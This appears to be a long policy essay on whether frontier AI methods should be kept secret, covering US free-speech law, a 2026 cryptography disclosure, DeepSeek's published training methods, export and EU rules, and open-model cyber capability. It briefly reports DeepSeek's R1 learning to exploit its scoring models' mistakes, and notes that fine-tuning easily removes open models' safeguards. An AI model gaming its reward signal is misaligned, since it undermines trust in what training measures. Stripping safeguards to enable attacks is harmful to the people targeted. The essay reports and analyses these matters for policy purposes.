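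The bird-flu board tried to publish a result without the methods, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but found that the people who could prevent harm wanted the methods. Frontier AI methods are as easy to write down as an encryption algorithm, but using them takes scarce chips, which limit their use somewhat as scarce plutonium limits the building of nuclear weapons. The scarcity of chips offers less protection as methods become more efficient.

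### What US courts would allow

American courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it. One justice wrote that the government could block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation, and Mark and Scher use this as the test for AI research.

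Mark and Scher first ask which parts of AI count as speech. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably does not protect weights, which nobody reads and which only instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and write that the appeals court in Bernstein's case declined to protect it. The court left that question open, which makes their conclusion about weights less certain. If they are right, the government has the least power over training algorithms, the part of AI that Aschenbrenner and MIRI most want to control.

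Classifying a paper would not be enough to keep it out of print. The Pentagon Papers were classified, and the government still had to ask a court to stop each newspaper from publishing them. To block a paper on efficient training, the government would have to show that publication leads directly to disaster. But someone would first have to read the paper, obtain the chips, train a model and then misuse it or lose control of it. Nobody has demonstrated a catastrophe caused by AI, whereas judges in the 1979 *Progressive* case knew what a hydrogen bomb does. The ruling in that case also binds no other court. Mark and Scher conclude that a restraint on publication would survive only with hard evidence.

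They think a licence for releasing models would be easier to defend. The rules would have to be clear and the decisions quick, developers would need the right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid people to train terrorist groups even in peaceful negotiation, without proof that the groups were about to attack. A model that could help terrorists make biological weapons fits this precedent better than a theory about superintelligence.

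Either policy would need a new law. Mark and Scher find no agency with the power to classify private AI research, and they doubt that a president could use the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for the military. Ordinary rule-making is also slow. Two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, plus 60 days of public comment, can take 240 days, during which the compute needed would halve if it falls threefold a year. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of the normal procedure, though this would also remove checks on how the agency used its power.

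Aschenbrenner's plan would face fewer constitutional obstacles than MIRI's. People who accept a security clearance agree to let the government review what they publish, and the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). MIRI's ban would also apply to people who never signed such an agreement. The government could defend limits on large training runs as rules about conduct, but a treaty cannot override the First Amendment, and US export rules exempt most published research.

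### The case against secret methods

Independent discovery probably limits how long a method stays secret. DeepSeek, for example, published a rival to OpenAI's method for training reasoning models within four months. Aschenbrenner could answer that even a short delay is valuable, which is true if the leader uses it to make its systems safe, but it is worth much less if every laboratory uses it to race the others. MIRI can't give this answer, because its proposal requires that nobody make the discovery for many years.

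Employees also take methods with them when they leave. Aschenbrenner had heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried to recruit nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper. He takes comfort from trading firms such as Jane Street, which stay profitable even though an employee could explain their strategies in an hour. But two months before his essay appeared, Jane Street had sued two former traders, accusing them of taking a strategy to a competitor. Trading firms in New York can also pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for a year or more, which AI companies in California mostly can't do.

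A broad ban would also discourage research it isn't meant to stop, since scientists can't always tell whether it covers an idea. Some would avoid the whole area rather than ask an official for permission. MIRI's proposed restrictions might have blocked training on human feedback, which OpenAI and DeepMind first developed partly as safety research and which later helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

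Secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the papers' publication. While documents are secret, outsiders can't check a claim that publishing them would threaten national security, and judges tend to defer to the people who have seen them.

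The companies that hold the secrets could also gain too much power. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in late 2025. Seventeen expected developers to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves or for governments. The researchers' most common worries were concentrated power and rapid progress that outsiders could not see. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually concerned. State secrecy would make such progress even harder to see, although Aschenbrenner would reply that a government can at least supervise what it classifies.

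### The cryptography statement of December 2026

In 2026 two AI companies kept important methods secret in cooperation with the US government, without a new law or court order. The methods were for attacking encryption, not building AI, but an AI had helped find them. Anthropic had published earlier results of this kind. Its July paper, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use.

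In November, Anthropic was more careful with a new attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption meant to resist quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) reports that the company showed the work privately to several cryptographers before publishing it. They found that the attack did not break any deployed standard in practice.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings inside the companies and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping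 anyone develop similar attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Withholding this method has a clearer purpose than withholding a better way to train a model. It gives banks and governments more time to switch to newer encryption standards, which use different mathematics and do not share the flaw. This resembles responsible disclosure of a software flaw, except that replacing encryption takes years and the two companies set no date for publication.

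It is less clear how voluntary the arrangement was. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused. An AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), also cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their research. AFP read the joint statement as a sign that the two companies were still running tests.

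So the companies seem to have agreed to continue their work but keep quiet about it. They defended this by citing *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), which had argued a day earlier that careful disclosure is different from slowing discovery. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supported giving defenders time to respond to a dangerous result, but warned that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, and that people trust a code because many experts have publicly tried to break it.

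Partial disclosure also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the NSA urged faster upgrades while other official statements played down the danger. Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. Outsiders still could not check the companies' reassurance without the missing details.

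Two companies made these discoveries independently within months of each other, so a third may well do the same and might keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that laboratories outside the United States were also doing such research. They moved up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

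## 2025: DeepSeek publishes its methods and the US withdraws its control on weights

By early 2024 most of the leading American laboratories had stopped explaining how they trained their best models. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, published the weights and a detailed report for both its language model V3, released on 26 December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released on 20 January 2025. A week before R1 came out, the Biden administration announced the first US export control on model weights. It covered only closed models, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

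### What DeepSeek disclosed

V3 uses a compressed form of attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. An ordinary transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every attention head. The key determines how much a later token draws on the earlier one, and the value is the information it receives. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek derives both from a single short list, c:

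c = W₁h
k = W₂c
v = W₃c

Here h is the layer's current description of the token, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are grids of weights that training adjusts. The model stores only c and a small extra key that records the token's position, and can rebuild the full keys (k) and values (v) as needed.

Each of V3's 61 layers has 128 attention heads, and each head has a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. An ordinary design would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer, while V3 stores 576. At two bytes per number, a document of 100,000 tokens takes up about 7 gigabytes of memory instead of 400. Most open models of 2024 already saved some memory by letting several heads share keys and values. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model stored 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, about 3.6 times as many as V3. Compressed attention mainly makes a model cheaper to run, especially on long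 texts.

V3 is also a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so a token takes about an eighteenth of the computing it would take if the model used them all. Developers spread the experts over many chips, and if too many tokens go to the same few experts, their chips take longer to finish and the other chips sit idle. Developers usually address this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model's predictions worse.

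DeepSeek instead gives each expert a small adjustable bonus, which it adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After each training step, it lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises the bonus of idle ones. Suppose expert A scores 0.80 for a token and expert B scores 0.78, but A is overloaded. With bonuses of −0.02 for A and +0.01 for B, the scores become 0.78 and 0.79, so the token goes to B. The bonus affects only the choice of experts, and the original scores still determine how much each chosen expert contributes. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

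DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values, so engineers have to scale the numbers to fit the available range, and one unusually large number can squeeze the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled them in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also found that its Nvidia H800 chips added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test. It fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the result with 16-bit numbers.

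Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with US export controls. V3's chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing, so DeepSeek wrote a schedule that let them do both at once. The controls may therefore have encouraged some of the methods that DeepSeek then published.

R1 added an ability that V3 mostly lacked, which was to work through hard problems in many steps. OpenAI had achieved this four months earlier with o1 but hadn't explained how. DeepSeek started from V3 and gave it questions with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions and coding tasks with tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the program gave each answer a reward. The training method compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

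Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Comparing the answers with one another removes the need for a second large model, which an older method, PPO, usually uses to estimate how well each answer should do.

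DeepSeek gave the first version, R1-Zero, no human examples of reasoning during this training. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its answers also became much longer, and it checked its work and changed approach more often. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations and further rounds of training.

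The method works best when a program can check the answer. For writing and general questions, DeepSeek had to use other models to score R1's answers. It found that R1 learned to exploit those models' mistakes if this training went on too long, so it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek didn't publish its training data or complete training code, so V3 and R1 are open-weight rather than open-source models. But in February 2025 it released some of the software behind its methods, including code for compressed attention and 8-bit arithmetic.

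### What the $5.576 million paid for

A common formula estimates training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Each active weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. V3 used 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

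6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and later stages took another 124,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million would cost $5.576 million. The compute estimate supports the chip-hours reported for the main run, because together they imply that each chip did about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of an H800's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers.

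Many people mistook this number for the cost of developing the model. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips. But DeepSeek had stated that its figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put DeepSeek's total spending on infrastructure at more than $1 billion, though the company used those machines for much more than V3. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $294,000 more, again at rental prices. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had also saved effort by distilling OpenAI's models.

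The $5.576 million figure is a better guide to the cost of copying V3 than to what DeepSeek itself spent. It excludes the cost of experiments, many of which a competitor can skip by reading the reports.

### How quickly one method spread

DeepSeek first published compressed attention in May 2024, in a paper on its earlier model V2, but the method became far better known through V3. In February 2025, less than two months after V3's release, two research groups posted papers on adapting existing models to use it. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites both papers and studies how well chips can run the method, which is another sign of interest in it.

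In July 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights that uses compressed attention. That was 14 months after the V2 paper and less than seven months after V3. Researchers adding the method to existing models were faster, needing only weeks once V3 had shown how well it worked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have adopted it too, but they don't disclose enough for outsiders to know.

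### The AI Diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025. The framework mostly concerned chip exports, but it also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The agency's reasons included the danger that advanced models would help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance (preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

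Companies based in the United States or 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely and outside countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS would normally refuse licences for companies based anywhere else. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on advanced chips subject to US export law. At the time, that law covered nearly all the chips suitable for such a large training run.

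According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the licence requirement did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or accompanying code. The rule addressed methods mainly in its security conditions for foreign data centres seeking a general permit to import chips. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), those operators had to guard secret training techniques as carefully as weights. They also had to limit how fast data could leave any system connected to controlled weights, with stricter rules wherever someone could extract the whole model within six months. For a model of 1.6 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, that threshold is about 100 kilobytes a second.

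None of this applied to open-weight models, and open models also reduced the number of closed ones that the rule covered. BIS exempted any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, and judged power by training compute. A closed model trained with C operations therefore needed a licence only if

C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ C_open

where C_open is the compute behind the most advanced open-weight model. If a company published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, every closed model below that level would become free to export. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was available to download. The threshold could rise in this way but not fall, since nobody can take back published weights.

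No open model had raised the threshold yet. The largest Llama 3.1 model had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and BIS believed that no existing model, open or closed, had reached 10²⁶. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put the threshold at roughly double the largest training runs of the time.

V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the rule's threshold, so the rule would not have covered it even as a closed model. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best closed models of 2024. Better methods had already weakened the rule's compute limit, and they would weaken the one in MIRI's draft treaty in the same way.

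### Why export law leaves published information alone

The exemption for open weights followed a much older principle. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology and software are generally outside US export rules once someone has made them available to the public "without restrictions" on further dissemination. Posting a file on a public website counts, as does presenting work at an open conference, according to SLAC's *Publicly Available*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), a scientist needs no licence to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal, because publication will make the results public.

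One reason for the principle is that a licence can't keep information from a foreign government that can read it in a library or download it. Another, constitutional reason is that requiring a licence to publish looks like a prior restraint, as Daniel Bernstein argued about his encryption program. The US government also decided in 1985 that it would normally either classify sensitive university research or leave it unrestricted.

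But the regulation still controls some encryption software after publication, along with certain files for making guns on 3D printers or similar machines. The government could try to add model weights to these exceptions to the exclusion, though it would probably have to defend the change in court. Weights released under a licence that restricts sharing might also not count as published, even if the developer calls the model open.

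Critics saw a contradiction in the Diffusion rule, which restricted sharing a model carefully with one customer more than releasing it to everyone. An American company that had trained a closed model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send a copy to a customer in India, and BIS would probably have refused. The same company could have put the weights on Hugging Face without a licence, and both the Indian customer and the Chinese army could have downloaded them.

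BIS had considered this and concluded that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks. The rule also made sense as a defence against theft, because the companies with the most powerful models had commercial reasons not to publish them, and a spy who stole one would not make it public. A control on closed weights could protect the lead as long as open models lagged behind. But it could not stop a company from publishing a model as strong as the leader's, and V3 suggested that a Chinese company might soon do so.

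### The Trump administration drops the rule and backs open models

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS also promised a replacement. The licence requirement for weights therefore never took effect in practice, and it is unknown how well it would have worked.

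Most of the opposition to the rule concerned chips, and its withdrawal had little to do with DeepSeek or open weights. American companies said the rule would hold back the industry, and EU officials feared it would limit Europe's access to chips. BIS itself complained of the burden on companies and the damage to relations with countries outside the favoured group.

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which encouraged developers to release open-source and open-weight models. The plan argued that these models could become global standards in business and research, and that American ones would then spread American values and influence. It left each developer to decide whether to publish, but proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power. It also asked the government to encourage smaller companies to use open models.

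A year earlier, NTIA had recommended only monitoring open weights. The Action Plan called for promoting them, although it also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that in August 2026 the administration still exempted open models from its voluntary reviews of new frontier models, though officials were considering a change.

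The plan concerned models that people can download and modify, and did not call for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to explain how they trained their closed models.

### OpenAI releases weights and Meta pulls back

In January 2025, shortly after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, after delaying them for more safety tests. The larger model has 117 billion weights and uses about 5 billion for each token. Its licence lets anyone use and modify it, including for profit.

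The release showed how a company can publish weights while keeping its most valuable methods secret. The architecture of gpt-oss combines mostly familiar parts, such as a mixture of experts and attention heads that share keys and values. OpenAI disclosed that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, similar to the 2.8 million H800 hours for DeepSeek's V3. But it gave far fewer details than DeepSeek about its training methods, didn't publish the data, and kept its strongest models closed.

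Meta, by contrast, moved away from open models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Özcan and colleagues note that Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell short of expectations. Meta published no assessment of the model against the company's own safety framework. Zuckerberg then hired a new team to build superintelligence. On 30 July 2025, a week after the Action Plan appeared, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. By December, news reports said that Meta was building a closed model, code-named Avocado, partly because of worries that DeepSeek had copied Llama's architecture.

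Zuckerberg publicly cited safety, but the reported worry about copying was commercial. If competitors could use Llama's design to build better models, Meta would be paying for their research. This could explain why Meta retreated while it was behind, even though a developer in that position usually has the least to lose by publishing. Meta was still among 25 companies and organisations that signed a letter in July 2026 asking Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*.

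DeepSeek's success led some Chinese companies to become more open. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, which had preferred closed models, began to publish the weights of some of its best ones. By the end of 2025, many of the strongest open-weight models came from China, even though the American government had just made open models a national goal.

### The EU exempts open models up to a limit

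Many countries' rules treat open and closed models alike. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) names the European Union's AI Act as a notable exception. The Act has imposed duties on the developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but it exempts developers of open-source models from some of them. They don't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on their models, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there.

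The Act defines open source differently from the Open Source Initiative. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it, but can keep the training code and training recipe secret. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, said in July 2025 that a ban on commercial use would disqualify a model, as would special conditions for companies with very many users. Llama's licence has such a condition, so Meta can't use the exemption for models under that licence.

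Developers of open models must still adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. This could require some of them, such as Moonshot with Kimi K3, to reveal more than they do now.

The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, though a developer can argue that its model is safe enough not to qualify. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public.

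| Open-weight model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of the US threshold (10²⁶) | Share of the EU threshold (10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest K2-Horizon model | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 2% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% | 33% |
| Largest Llama 3.1 model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% | 380% |

V3 was therefore below the European line as well, though the Commission can lower the threshold as methods improve.

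Some of the extra duties make little sense once the weights are public. There is no need to protect the weights from theft when anyone can download them, and a developer can't easily learn of an incident on somebody else's computer. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, acknowledges the second problem. Özcan and colleagues explain that developers of open models who follow the code should concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model. Mistral agreed to follow the code, but Meta refused.

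People who modify an open model mostly escape these duties. The Commission's guidance normally treats them as the developer of a new model only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

The exemption remains in place as of late 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025, including V3 and the original R1, comply with the Act.

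## 2025 to 2026: testing what an open release adds

The European exemption and the abandoned American rule both sorted models by training compute, which is a poor guide to what people can do with a given model. During 2025 and 2026, developers and government institutes began to measure this more directly. The results help estimate a release's marginal risk, but they don't settle how large it is.

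### The gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day t in that period, it took the best open model available and looked for s, the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap is the average over all n days:

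G = (1/n) · Σ (t − s)

The result depends on what counts as catching up. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap grows to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out in November 2025, five months before K2.6. But the plausible ranges for K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and Gemini 3 Pro (150.8 to 161.4) largely overlap, so the two may well be equally capable.

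In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber abilities. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also has models attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that range as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

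Later estimates of the gap are closer to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a gap of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| What was measured | Who measured it | Date in 2026 | Gap |
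|---|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | Epoch AI | May | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Short cyber tasks | AISI | July | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for V4-Pro |
| Simulated network attack | AISI | July | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for V4-Pro |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September | About 7 months |
| Cyber benchmarks combined | Epoch AI | October | 6–7 months |

Open models seem to lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also has fewer cyber ranges for testing long tasks than it has short tasks, so it treats the larger gap on long tasks as weaker evidence.

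Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open models. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. The index also leaves out closed models that their developers haven't released, so the gap between open models and the best model inside a laboratory could be larger than any of these figures. AISI's tests are slightly biased against open models, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

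The measured gap also depends on the method of counting. AISI compares release dates, so it measures the gap on the day an open model comes out. Epoch AI's general index counts every day. If a new open model appears every three months and is four months behind at release, the gap grows to seven months just before the next release and averages five and a half.

It is therefore hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months for 2023–25 to four in early 2026, but that change is smaller than the difference between the figures its two rules produce.

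Open models are also cheaper to run, which can partly make up for their being less capable. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if every attempt gets stuck at the same step.

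### From a gap to a date

The gap gives a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model offered only to selected organisations. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If we add AISI's gap of four to seven months, an open model should manage the same between August and November 2026. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would be between October 2026 and April 2027.

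The calculation assumes that the gap stays the same. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and the earlier results don't show how long open developers will take to repeat it. The calculation also assumes that the gap on this one range is close to the gap on cyber tasks in general, and that whoever builds such a model will publish it. It counts from when Anthropic announced the model, although a spy could have stolen it earlier. Even if these assumptions hold, the date is only an estimate of when an open model would succeed in a simulation. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, so a real company's network could be much harder to attack.

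Evidence from the following months suggests that the early end of the range was too early. The Decoder reports that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 that summer, it was the strongest open model on cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. If Barry's gap is measured back from GLM-5.3's announcement on 14 August, that model matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

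But attackers don't need a model that matches Mythos Preview in everything. Shortly after GLM-5.2 came out, the security company Semgrep found it slightly better than Claude at detecting one common type of flaw. Semgrep's co-founder told SC Media that no open model came close to Mythos at the harder job of turning a flaw into a working attack. By October, GLM-5.3 could do a limited version of that job. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, so it didn't have to discover the flaws itself.

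### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it also published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled, well-funded group trained it further for harmful purposes, whereas most safety tests examine a model as its developer ships it.

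OpenAI therefore did the training itself. It made private versions of the larger gpt-oss model that were as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared them with other models. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method and suggested improvements.

One comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of its safety policy in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both areas, so OpenAI concluded that it was also below High.

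The other comparison, a test of marginal risk, was with open models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open models but would not advance them substantially. These results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology, in which gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Other leading open models scored about the same as gpt-oss, and the best models were within five points of the estimate for human experts. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The gpt-oss release was therefore easier to justify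 by comparison with o3 than with GPT-5.

OpenAI's study was more demanding than a test of the model as shipped, and it is a reasonable way to look for danger before a release. But it only sets a lower limit on what gpt-oss can do, because another group might have better data or more time, and training methods keep improving after the weights are public. For example, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows the main run, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.2 had been public for about two months by then. A test of GLM-5.2 at its release would have missed whatever Z.ai added later, and outsiders with enough skill and chips might have found some of the same improvements.

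The results also depend on which attacker the tester assumes. Zhang argues that developers should describe the attacker before testing, including their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model that adds nothing for a state weapons programme might add a lot for a small group with one trained biologist. If a developer doesn't specify the attacker, nobody can tell which of these risks a reassuring result rules out.

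A high score on written questions doesn't prove that a person could carry out the laboratory work, and a model with a low score may still be dangerous. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A company with the same uncertainty about an open model has to decide whether to accept the risk before publishing it.

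### Safeguards that might survive release

The ordinary safeguards on an open model are easy to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few requests in AISI's cyber tests, but the refusals hardly slowed AISI down. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make that so difficult that few people manage it.

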